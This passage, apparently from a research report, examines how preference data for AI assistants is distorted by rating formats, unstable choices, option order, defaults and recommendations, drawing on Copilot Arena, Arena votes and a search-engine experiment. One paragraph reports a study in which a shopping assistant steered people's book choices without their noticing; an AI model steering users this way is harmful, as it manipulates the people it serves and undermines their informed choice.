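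That overstates how much people contradicted themselves. In 45.0% of cases, one method gave "equal" and the other gave a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of cases, about a third of those where both picked a winner. Some of this may also be disagreement between people, because Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and comparisons independently and don't make clear whether the same people gave both. Even so, people seemed to weigh different things in the two tasks. In one example, people preferred a dense response to a dull one when comparing them, but the dense response lost marks for its density when rated alone.

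The choice between comparisons and ratings also affected which assistant looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the first reward model raised the win rate against a reference assistant by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the order reversed, with gains of about 4 points for the first and 5 for the second.

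*PRISM-X* gives cleaner evidence, because the same people did both tasks in one sitting. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to four AI models side by side, then rate each conversation from 0 to 100 and rank all four. In 68.8% of trials, the conversation a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most people clearly had some preference, but in nearly a third of trials their favourite depended on whether they were rating or ranking, even though they did the two at most a few minutes apart. These differences largely disappeared in the totals, and both methods put the four models in the same order.

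### Choosing again days later

Few studies have asked people to repeat a choice between AI responses after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so small a sample, this difference could be chance. Some of the 24 mismatches may not be full reversals, because the scale included "about the same".

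Ignoring ties, a repeat rate of 68% fits two different accounts of these people. In one, they have preferences but choose with random error, picking their favourite in every pair 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the other, they mostly have non-attitudes, with a firm preference on 36% of pairs and in effect a coin toss on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third round of questions wouldn't tell the accounts apart, because both predict the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. After four rounds the predictions are 41% and 44%, which only a large study could distinguish. Researchers therefore need other evidence as well, such as whether people's choices change when the wording does.

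In a much larger repeat study, on moral choices rather than AI responses, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the details shuffled. People departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on comparisons they found harder. On the least stable comparisons, they gave their usual answer about 80% of the time, roughly as often as the ten returning participants did with AI responses.

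Some of these changes may have been changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. Those who relied on fewer facts could have done so after reflection or to save effort. If they had reflected, their later answers are better evidence of what they want, and a developer who averages them with the earlier ones mixes in views they have given up.

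People may be steadier in their general views than in particular choices. Kirk and colleagues showed participants descriptions of how AI should behave that the participants had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But Wu's participants mostly accepted choices they had never made as their own, so this kind of agreement is fairly weak evidence of stable views.

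### What averaging can fix

Defenders of the standard method can accept most of this, because many comparisons involve one response that is plainly better, and people don't need a settled philosophy of helpfulness to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that preferences are probably stable in such cases. Consistent with this, kidney choices were steadier when fewer considerations conflicted, and the pairs on which Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagreed were closer in quality than the rest. People can also be consistent about AI responses when the question is well defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two responses were, and gave stable answers when they saw the same pairs later in the opposite order.

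For closer pairs, defenders rely on random errors cancelling out across many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with reliability of at least 0.966 out of 1. So preferences estimated from a group can be very reproducible even if each person's choices are not.

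A reproducible answer can still be wrong, because any cue that sways people in one half will also sway people in the other. In PluriHarms, 22.2% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two differently worded questions about reverse-engineering an app, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. A similar share of raters, 24.2%, had large differences between their ratings of the two reactor prompts, but those averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The individual differences cancelled out for the app questions, while the wording of the reactor prompts pushed more raters in one direction.

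Non-attitudes can decide which response wins a vote. Suppose 60% of users have a real preference between a short response, A, and a long one, B, and choose A 60% of the time. The other 40% have no preference. If they choose at random, A gets 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56% of the votes and wins. If they choose B 80% of the time because it looks more thorough, A gets 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% and loses.

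*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a statistical model that assumes a true preference behind each comparison, which may be a tie, and estimates how often each annotator departs from it. This is useful when some annotators are careless and others are not. If most annotators share a habit, such as favouring long text, the model cannot separate that habit from the true preference because the annotators agree with each other.

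Averaging also describes only the group. A developer who wants to personalise an assistant has to learn what one user likes from that user's own choices. If the user picks their favourite of two responses 80% of the time, a single choice will mislead the developer one time in five. Taking the majority of three independent choices between the same two responses would reduce that to about one in ten. But chat users seldom get to repeat a choice, so the developer has to combine choices between different responses and assume that the user wanted the same thing each time.

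## How the order of options changes what users choose

Users tend to choose whichever option comes first, and averaging over many users can't remove this habit. Programmers using one research tool accepted the upper of two code suggestions 86% of the time, even though the tool ordered them at random. The measured effect is much smaller in side-by-side chat votes.

### Reasons for taking the first option

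Suppose a programmer sees two suggestions, one above the other, and accepts the top one. There are at least five possible reasons:

1. They looked no further than the top suggestion, and would have taken it whatever the other one contained.
2. They read the top suggestion, found it good enough and stopped.
3. They assumed that the tool lists its best suggestion first, as a search engine does.
4. The top suggestion took an easier keystroke.
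5. They read both, saw no difference that mattered, and broke the tie by taking the top one.

A developer should draw different conclusions from these three cases. A programmer who stopped at a good-enough suggestion found it acceptable but might have liked the other one more. Someone who broke a tie found the two about equally good. A programmer who chose the top suggestion to avoid holding down Shift may even have slightly preferred the bottom one.

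Users would also respond differently to changes in the screen depending on why they choose the top suggestion. If that suggestion is plainly broken, a programmer who wants something good enough will move on to the second, while one who reads only the first won't. Telling users that the order is random removes any reason to assume that the best comes first. If Tab accepted the bottom suggestion instead, users who press Tab out of habit would choose the bottom one. If there were a tie button, users who see no difference could press that instead.

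In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot and wrote two scenarios inspired by what they saw. In one, a confident programmer who knows what the next line should be takes a fraction of a second to check a short suggestion and accept it. In the other, a programmer who is new to a plotting library opens a panel of up to ten suggestions, reads the first three, and copies part of the first. The first three look alike, which reassures her that Copilot has understood the task. It is sensible for her to stop there, but she never finds out whether a later suggestion was better.

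*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up parallel online markets with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, which made success more unequal and harder to predict. The effect was stronger when the site listed songs by popularity than when it arranged them at random on a grid. Visitors may have taken a high place as a recommendation, or may just have started at the top and lost patience, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Either way, each download helped keep a song near the top, where more people would find it. A developer who lists the most frequently accepted suggestion first could create the same loop. The loop has limits, though, since songs that people liked in the market without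 download counts tended to recover eventually.

The first option may have a large lead because people prefer it, rather than because it comes first. In *decentralised autonomous organisations*, online groups that make decisions by vote, the first choice on the ballot received 70% of the voting power, according to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026). But many of these ballots list "approve" before "reject", and members may approve of most proposals. As in the earlier example where A always appears first, the votes alone can't separate the effect of position from members' preferences.

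### Two code suggestions and two keys

Copilot Arena, a free extension for the code editor VS Code built by Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), avoided that problem by shuffling the order. When a programmer paused, the extension showed completions from two different AI models, one above the other. Tab accepted the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and a programmer who liked neither could keep typing. The extension waited until both completions were ready, so a faster model couldn't gain an advantage by appearing sooner. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models and chose the top completion 86% of the time.

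Chi and colleagues checked whether users were pressing Tab by instinct. The median time to choose the top completion was 6 seconds, which they took as a sign that the choice was not automatic. The median for the bottom completion was 9 seconds, which they attributed to more careful comparison.

Six seconds makes a pure reflex unlikely in most cases, but it is also enough time to read one short completion and decide that it is good enough. The timer doesn't record which completion the programmer was reading. The times also don't rule out the keystroke as a cause, because a programmer could read both completions, find them equally useful, and press the easier key.

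Chi and colleagues found that users who chose the bottom completion took longer to decide when the two completions were more similar, as one would expect if these users were comparing them. There was no such trend among users who chose the top one. If most of those users had also been comparing, similar pairs should have slowed them down too. So it seems likely that many of them stopped at the top completion, either because it was good enough or because they weren't looking any further.

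The same result counts somewhat against tie-breaking as the main cause, since people usually have to compare two options to find that they are tied. A rough calculation also counts against it. Copilot Arena had no tie button, but Arena's chat site does. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that, across 1.8 million votes on that site, ties made up 35% of votes between unrelated models and 44% of those between versions of the same model. Suppose that 35% of Copilot Arena's users also saw a tie and all took the top completion, while everyone else split evenly. The top completion would get 35% + 32.5%, or about 68%. For it to reach 86%, 72% of users would have to see a tie. Short pieces of code may well look alike more often than chat answers do, but probably not that often.

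When two models wrote the same code, the Copilot Arena extension displayed only one copy. This was sensible for programmers trying to get their work done, but it removed the pairs that would have measured the position effect most directly.

### Models that win from the bottom

In an earlier analysis of Copilot Arena, Arena found that users chose the top completion 82% of the time. Position affected some models more than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 won 23.4% of the time when its completion appeared at the bottom, compared with 12.8% for Gemini Flash. At the top, their win rates were similar, at 86.7% and 85%.

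Arena had no explanation for this pattern at the time. It is hard to explain by supposing that only careful users read as far as the bottom completion, making quality matter more there. Those same users would sometimes see Gemini Flash on top, and should then have rejected it more often than Sonnet. Chance may explain part of the pattern, as may differences in which models Gemini Flash and Sonnet were compared against.

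In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used Copilot Arena's votes to test how well AI models predict programmers' preferences. They kept only the votes for the second completion, because users who took the first might never have looked at the other. This precaution is reasonable, since someone who pressed Shift-Tab to accept the second completion had almost certainly noticed that there were two.

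If the votes split as they did in the original study, the filter discards 86 of every 100. It also leaves every remaining example with the same answer, so a program that always picked the second completion would score 100% without reading any code. Mittal and colleagues guarded against this by having the AI models judge each pair in both orders. A harder problem is that the remaining votes come disproportionately from patient users and from pairs where the top completion was poor. What mattered to those users may matter less to other users.

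There is some evidence that the remaining votes reflect real differences in the code. On a sample of 30, human annotators' majority view matched the user's choice 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a set of code edits and 70% for chats about code. But the sample is small, and without a matching figure for votes for the top completion, it's hard to know how much the filter helped.

### Left and right in chat votes

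People who compare chat answers side by side seem to be much less affected by position. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, estimated the effect using public votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The model listed second gained 2.7 rating points, with a margin of error of 2.4. For comparison, 50 points separated the best model from the tenth best. In an even contest, that 2.7-point advantage would raise a model's chance of winning by less than half a percentage point.

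*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons with randomised positions. This is good evidence that neither position had an advantage on average, provided the recorded positions are the ones voters saw. If the researchers shuffled the responses again after the vote, the result would be close to 50% however strongly voters favoured one position.

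The effect was larger among paid annotators. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) combined several people's judgments of each pair of responses. The second response won 41.6% of pairs, the first won 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the second response won 53%. Its lead was especially large where the winner was only "slightly better" (18.5% against 14.8%), which is where a small effect of position should matter most.

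Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may have made a stronger impression because annotators read it later. They also point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the preference for them would reflect quality. In separate helpfulness scores, annotators also rated the second response higher by a similar amount. This is consistent with the second response being better, but the same annotators gave the scores and the preferences, so the order could have affected both.

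Several differences might explain why position matters so much less in these votes than in Copilot Arena. Visitors to Arena's chat site come to compare models, can call a tie, and can vote for either side with equal effort. Programmers using Copilot Arena mostly want to get on with their code. These studies don't show which difference matters most. Users of ChatGPT's two-answer screen may be in a situation closer to the programmers', because the question interrupts what they were doing.

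Position can affect individual users' choices even when its average effect is near zero. Suppose half of users favour the left response by 1 on the log-odds scale and half favour the right by the same amount. Their habits cancel out when the two responses are equally good. But a response that would otherwise win 62% of votes would win 82% from one group and 38% from the other, or 60% on average, so the difference in quality looks slightly smaller than it is.

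### What random order leaves uncorrected

Copilot Arena's figures allow an estimate of how much a position effect shrinks the measured difference in quality between two options when their order is random. If users choose the top option 86% of the time when both are equally good, the position effect *b* is the natural logarithm of 86/14, or 1.815. Suppose option A is better than B, with a quality gap *d* of 0.5 in log-odds. Without a position effect, A would win 62% of the time. With it, A's log-odds are 0.5 + 1.815 when A comes first and 0.5 − 1.815 when A comes second, so A wins 91% of the time from the first position and 21% from the second.

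If a developer shows each order half the time, A still wins, with an average of 56% of the votes, but a model with no term for position would estimate the gap at 0.24, about half its true size. The developer would also need roughly four times as many votes to show that A is better, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of A's lead over 50%, which has fallen from 12 points to 6.

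The loss is worse if the position effect comes from people who don't read both options. Suppose 72% of users take the top option without reading it, and the other 28% read both. If the options are equally good, the top one again gets 72% + 14% = 86%. If A is better by 0.5, those who read both choose it 62% of the time, so it wins 89% of the time when it is first and 17% when it is second. The average is 53%, which gives an estimated gap of 0.14 instead of 0.5.

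The position effect may help explain why the models on Copilot Arena's leaderboard look so close together. Chi and colleagues report scores from 0.07 for the best model to −0.15 for the worst, so the best should beat the worst only about 55% of the time. Their calculation doesn't include a position effect. If position adds 1.815 to the log-odds of choosing the top completion, the best model would win about 61% of the time without that effect. If instead 72% of users take the top completion unread, the best model would win about 70% of the time among those who read both. The ranking stays the same in either case, but a programmer deciding whether to switch models might care about the difference between 55% and 70%.

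Randomizing the order is sure to preserve the right winner only if appearing first helps both options equally. Suppose that A is better by 0.2 in log-odds, and that appearing first adds 0.5 to A's log-odds but 1.5 to B's, perhaps because B is long enough to push A off the screen. A then wins 67% of the time when it appears first and 21% when it appears second, for an average of 44%, so it loses overall despite being the better option.

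### Adding a term for position

A developer can do better by recording which option came first and using votes from both orders to separate *b* from the quality gap, as described earlier. *DIAL* (2026) traces this idea to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Dekoninck and colleagues got their figure of 2.7 points from a model of this kind. Others rely on random order alone. The rating formula in *RSI Arena* (2026), for instance, distinguishes left from right and adjusts for the style of the answers, but has no separate term for the side an answer appears on.

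The position term can't help if the same option always came first. *DIAL* notes that whether a developer can estimate the effect at all depends on which comparisons they collected. The term can also mislead if position doesn't act as a constant push. The table compares three estimates of the gap under both accounts of Copilot Arena's 86%. The true gap is 0.5 in both columns.

| | Position adds 1.815 to the log-odds | 72% of users take the top option unread |
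|---|---|---|
| A's share when first | 91% | 89% |
| A's share when second | 21% | 17% |
| A's average share | 56% | 53% |
| Gap estimated from the average | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Gap estimated with a position term | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gap estimated from votes for the second option only | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The last row applies the filter that Mittal and colleagues used, though they did not use it to estimate gaps between models. If most users take the top option unread, the filter gives the correct gap, because every vote for the second option comes from someone who read both. If position is a constant push toward the top option, the filter exaggerates the gap. A wins 21% of the time from the second position and B wins 9%, so A gets 70% of the votes the filter keeps. The position term is exactly right when the push is constant, but it recovers little more than half of the gap when most users take the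 top option unread.

These shares fit both accounts. A developer who saw A win 91% of the time from the first position and 21% from the second could conclude that the gap is 0.5 and position adds 1.815. But the shares would be the same if 70% of users took the top option unread and the other 30% chose A 70% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.86. Votes on a very uneven pair would distinguish the two accounts, while more votes on this pair would not. Suppose a correct piece of code appeared below a plainly broken one. A constant position effect of 1.815 would hardly matter, and nearly everyone would choose the correct code, but at most 30% would choose it if 70% of users took the top option unread.

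A developer could also combine the two accounts in one model. Bakshi and colleagues do something similar for AI judges, with a model that includes terms for position and for the chance that the judge picks at random. A version for people could include the share of users who choose the top option without reading it. To estimate that share, the developer would need pairs of responses whose differences in quality range from small to large.

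A single position term also assumes that position helps every model by the same amount. Separate estimates for each model, based on Arena's reported figures, put the position effect at about 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.8 for Gemini Flash. Small errors of this kind may not matter much if each option appears first equally often. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) examined a related choice in modelling an AI judge and found that estimating a separate position effect for each quality compared hardly changed the scores.

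### Giving some votes more weight

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects for unequal opportunities by giving more weight to votes that had less chance of occurring. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people vote on games built by AI agents, uses it to correct for differences in how often pairs of agents are shown. If the site showed one pair half as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts twice as much.

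The same method can correct for uneven ordering. Suppose a tool puts A first in 90% of displays. With a constant push of 1.815 and a gap of 0.5, A would win 84% of all votes, mostly because of its position. The developer can divide each vote by the chance of its display order, so votes with A first count 1/0.9 and votes with A second count 1/0.1. A's share then falls to 56%, the same as under random order, so the gap still looks half its true size. The method cannot work if A always comes first, because there are no votes from the other order to weight.

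A more ambitious version divides each acceptance by the chance that the user read the option. Suppose that 1,000 programmers are shown a suggestion at the bottom of the screen, 400 read that far, and 240 accept it. The raw acceptance rate is 24%. Only 40% of the programmers read the suggestion, so each acceptance counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 acceptances. This brings the total to 600 and the rate to 60%, which is the rate among those who read the suggestion.

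The log records the 240 people who accepted the suggestion but not the 400 who read it. If only 300 people had read it, the true rate would be 80%. The developer therefore has to measure reading separately, for example by tracking people's eyes in a laboratory, and then assume that users at home read the same way. Misclicks also matter more when very few people read an option. At a reading rate of 2%, each acceptance counts as 50, so a handful of misclicks can change the result.

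Even if the reading rate is accurate, the 60% may not hold for all users, because the people who reach the bottom suggestion are often those who disliked the top one. They may be harder to please than other users, or more desperate for anything that works. Weighting by attention also doesn't correct for users who read both suggestions but take the top one because they think the tool recommends it, or because Tab is easier to press.

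## How defaults and recommended options change what users choose

A default is the option a user gets by doing nothing, for example by typing a question without checking which model will answer it. By contrast, a programmer who accepts the top suggestion still has to press a key. The default effect is the extra share an option gains by being the default. It can hide preferences more thoroughly than the order of options can, because some of the people counted as choosing the default never knew there were alternatives.

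### Three reasons to stay with a default

People may keep a default because switching takes effort, because they read the default as advice, or because they already think of it as theirs. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these reasons ease, endorsement and endowment. Any of them could explain why a user never changes an assistant's default setting of short answers.

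A user who would rather have long answers might still keep a default of short ones because switching takes effort. If finding the setting takes two minutes and longer answers would save five seconds per question, switching saves time only after 24 questions. A user who considered this and kept the default must have had a weak preference for long answers, if any, or few questions to ask. But a user who never noticed the setting might strongly prefer long answers, and the log would look the same.

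The user may instead keep the default of short answers because they assume the developer knows which length suits most people. The same user would have kept long answers if the developer had preset those, so a developer who counts this user as favouring short answers is largely measuring its own opinion.

Feeling that a setting is already theirs affects what users prefer, because people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Someone used to short answers would mind losing speed more than they would enjoy gaining detail, while someone who started with long answers would mind losing the detail. Both would sincerely say that they prefer what they have, and would probably keep it even if switching took one click. Their preferences are real, but they come from the default, since each person would have preferred the other setting if they had started with it.

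### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between groups who got an option unless they opted out and groups who got it only if they opted in, covering 73,675 people in total. On average, making the option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. This is the difference between a "yes" default and a "no" default, so if the effect is symmetrical, two equally popular options would split about 64% to 36% in favour of the default.

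The default's effect varied a lot between comparisons. It was significant and positive in 46 and not significant in ten, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the default option. White (2021) points out in *The Limits of Defaults* that the explanations Jachimowicz and colleagues tested accounted for only 6.7% of this variation.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to make the default look like advice, make it look like the status quo, or make it take effort to change. Defaults that looked like advice or the status quo had larger effects, while the rating for effort made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that effort is unimportant, because few of the studies varied it much. Governments sometimes vary it more. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, and later required a notarised statement.

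Later research has questioned whether nudges (changes in how a choice is presented, such as setting a default) work at all. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected that figure for studies that probably went unpublished, and the average fell to 0.04. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the correction, which assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, the small number of negative published results implies that many others are missing. But if most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same even if none were missing.

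Neither average estimates the effect of defaults alone, because the 2022 data also include interventions such as larger portions in a cafeteria. The Behavioral Scientist reports a corrected effect of 0.12 for "structure" nudges, but that category also mixes defaults with other interventions. A researcher quoted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, who was sceptical of the 2022 result, still called default effects "some of the biggest you will find". Jachimowicz and colleagues also checked for missing studies and found that larger effects were more likely to be missing, though they advise caution about this finding. Default effects are probably real and often large, but a developer can't just subtract 27 points from the share of users who keep a setting to find how many prefer it.

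### The search-engine experiment

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that separates several reasons people stay with a default. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited Americans who searched the web on a desktop or laptop, and recorded their searches for two months through a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

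| Group | Treatment | Bing's share in the paid period | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read about browser bookmarks | – | 1% |
| Active choice | Had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, then got help setting it | – | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to make an active choice | 60% | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left alone | 73% | 40% |

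The shares include people who turned down the money.

Asking people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Only 1.2% of Google users in the active-choice group chose to switch, so most of the others were not staying with Google out of laziness or because they had never thought about switching. Among people who started with Bing, 14% switched to Google when asked, but that group had only 32 people.

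More people chose Bing after trying it. Of those who took the payment and used Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when they next had to choose. In an exit survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Allcott and colleagues interpret this mainly as learning. But Bing had been the participants' default for two weeks, so some may have kept it because it had come to feel like theirs.

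Their ratings are some evidence of learning. Before the trial, people rated Google's quality well above Bing's, and the gap shrank by about a third afterwards. For some participants, the extension had secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, and their opinion of Bing improved much less. The ratings therefore depended at least partly on how well Bing had worked. Still, reversing the results lowered Bing's share of searches by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, so people's behaviour was less sensitive to quality than their ratings were.

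The default-change group shows the effect of inattention. Two months after a two-day payment, Bing's share in this group was almost double its share in the paid-trial group, partly because more people accepted the easier offer (81%, compared with 58% of those offered $10 for two weeks). Among people who accepted and met the conditions, Bing's final share was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the paid-trial group. When the researchers asked people in the default-change group why they were still using Bing, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. Continued use was therefore about as likely to result from forgetting or avoiding effort as from preference.

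Many of the preferences were also weak. Offering users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%. But some people cared a good deal, since about a quarter of searches still went to Google when the offer was $25. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching was negligible but that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice.

### Assistants preset on phones and browsers

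Applying these results to an assistant preset on a phone or browser takes some guesswork, because the experiment covered only desktop search. If the 34% figure also applied to assistants and everyone else used the one they preferred, an alternative that half of people preferred would get 0.66 × 50% = 33% of users. About 76% of people would have to prefer the alternative for it to have as many users as the preset one.

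A choice screen shown during setup would draw people's attention to the choice, but they would mostly be choosing between assistants they hadn't tried. Allcott and colleagues estimate that such a screen in Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 per user per year, because many would end up using a search engine they like much less. They also simulate a compromise in which everyone starts with Bing and sees a choice screen some time later. Google would lose 15 points of market share, and users would be about as well off as before. This suggests giving more weight to choices by people who have used both assistants when a developer wants to know which one people prefer.

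The default effect could be stronger for assistants than for search engines. Allcott and colleagues warn that switching may be harder on phones, and users who leave an assistant that remembers past conversations can lose that history. On the other hand, people may be more willing to use a second assistant than a second search engine. Only 6.6% of the participants did more than a tenth of their searches outside their default search engine.

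### Models behind a menu

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select it from a menu. GPT-5's router then began selecting one for some questions. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) quotes figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted three days after the launch. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. The programmer Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch to a reasoning model.

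Neither the earlier nor the later figures measure how many people wanted a reasoning model. People who ignored the menu may have disliked waiting or not known what the models' names meant. After the change, the total included anyone the router sent to a reasoning model, whether or not they noticed. The later figures also come from the first days of a new release, when many people were trying it out.

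Some evidence suggests that users did prefer the fast models. The Decoder, citing a source, reports that the router reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning could take minutes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company cut the standard thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users prefer faster responses. Using ChatGPT less seems to be better evidence of preference than ignoring a menu, because these users had at least experienced the slow answers. But reasoning models also cost more to run, so OpenAI had another reason to remove the router for free users.

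The usage figures for GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, are also hard to interpret. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out and restored it for paying users who asked for it back. Altman posted that the company would "watch usage" in deciding how long to keep older models (also quoted in Willison, 2025). In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

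Many of the 99.9% of users who did not use GPT-4o on a given day had no way to choose it, because only paying subscribers had the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Suppose that 5% of users could select GPT-4o, 20% of those knew it was still available, 20% of those who knew preferred it, and half of those who preferred it used it on a given day. Daily use would be 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1%. It would also be 0.1% if everyone with access knew about GPT-4o and the 2% who preferred it used it every day. The published figure is therefore consistent with either 20% or 2% of users who could select GPT-4o and knew about it preferring it.

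Low use is better evidence here than it was for Bing, since many ChatGPT users had spent months with GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it. But a count of users doesn't show how much they care. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt against GPT-4o's retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality. The protesters may not have been typical of GPT-4o's users, because people content to switch had no reason to protest.

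Putting a model behind a menu can reduce its use, and the company may then cite the low use as a reason to retire it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5, listing them among older models with "limited usage". By then, only paying users could reach them, and only through the settings. OpenAI may have moved them there because few people were using them. Low use is a fair reason to stop paying to run a model, but it is weak evidence that few people would want the model if they could easily find it.

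### Options marked "recommended"

An assistant can steer users while asking what they want by labelling one answer "recommended", for example when it asks whether an app should be native or cross-platform. Either answer takes one click and the user has neither yet, so the label works mainly as advice. A user who follows it may be a beginner who trusts the assistant or an experienced developer who reached the same conclusion independently. Choosing against the label is more informative, because the user has turned down advice. If the recommended answer also always comes first, the log mixes the effects of label, position and quality.

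Advice can also be unlabeled. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), people chose between two books after questioning a digital shopping assistant about them. As the title indicates, the assistant could steer people's choices without their noticing. The purchase was hypothetical, so participants had little to lose by following its advice.

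Developers can reduce the influence of recommendations on their measure of what users prefer by looking at what users do after following one. OpenAI says that in August 2026 ChatGPT began to rank recommended plugins (add-ons that connect it to other services) higher if people keep using them after installation. A prominent recommendation can get someone to install a plugin, but it has less influence on whether they still use it a month later.

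### Suggestions accepted with one key

Code suggestions both imply advice and save effort, since pressing Tab, as in Copilot Arena, is quicker than typing the line. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how critically students evaluate the suggestions they accept in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. Their tool, Clover, suggests one line of code at a time and occasionally offers a line that deliberately doesn't fit, such as one that lowers a counter when the program needs to raise it. A student who accepts that line fails an attention check. The 55 students in the study were taking a first-year programming course. They had an hour to solve one problem and didn't know about the checks.

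Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab failed far more of the checks. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that both measures put the students in the same order. Students who took longer to respond to suggestions tended to fail fewer checks, but this correlation was much weaker, at −0.26.

These are only correlations, and the first is partly built into the measures, because a student who accepts a bad line with Tab both fails a check and raises their Tab rate. Weaker programmers may also accept more suggestions and miss more errors, however carefully they read. Tab use was only weakly correlated with the number of tests students' programs passed (−0.10).

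Even so, the study suggests that an acceptance is better evidence from some people than from others. Suppose one student accepts 90% of good lines and 80% of bad ones, while another accepts 60% of good lines and 5% of bad ones. The first student is only about 1.1 times as likely to accept a good line as a bad one, and the second is 12 times as likely. If good and bad lines are equally common, the first student also accepts more than twice as many lines overall. A developer who pools their acceptances will therefore get most of the data from the less discriminating student.

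Many acceptances were also provisional. After pressing Tab, students left the line alone about 17 times on average and immediately edited it about 18 times.

### When following a default is sensible

Keeping a default can be a good decision for someone who knows less than the person who set it. The Decoder says that most ChatGPT users don't know the models have different capabilities, and that those who do often can't tell which one suits a question. The router, which chooses a model for the user, can draw on much more evidence. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI trains it partly on how often people prefer each model's responses and on measured correctness. A user who leaves the choice to the router may well get better answers than one who picks a model by name.

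People also seem to consider who is advising them. Research by Tannenbaum and others, cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues, found that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them. Defaults also often match what people would choose anyway. In the active-choice group, for example, nearly all Google users kept Google.

If users keep a default because they trust the company that set it, the company learns little about whether they like the option itself. The company may have chosen the default because it believed users would like it, in which case the number who kept it partly reflects the company's own guess. It could learn more by assigning users different defaults at random.

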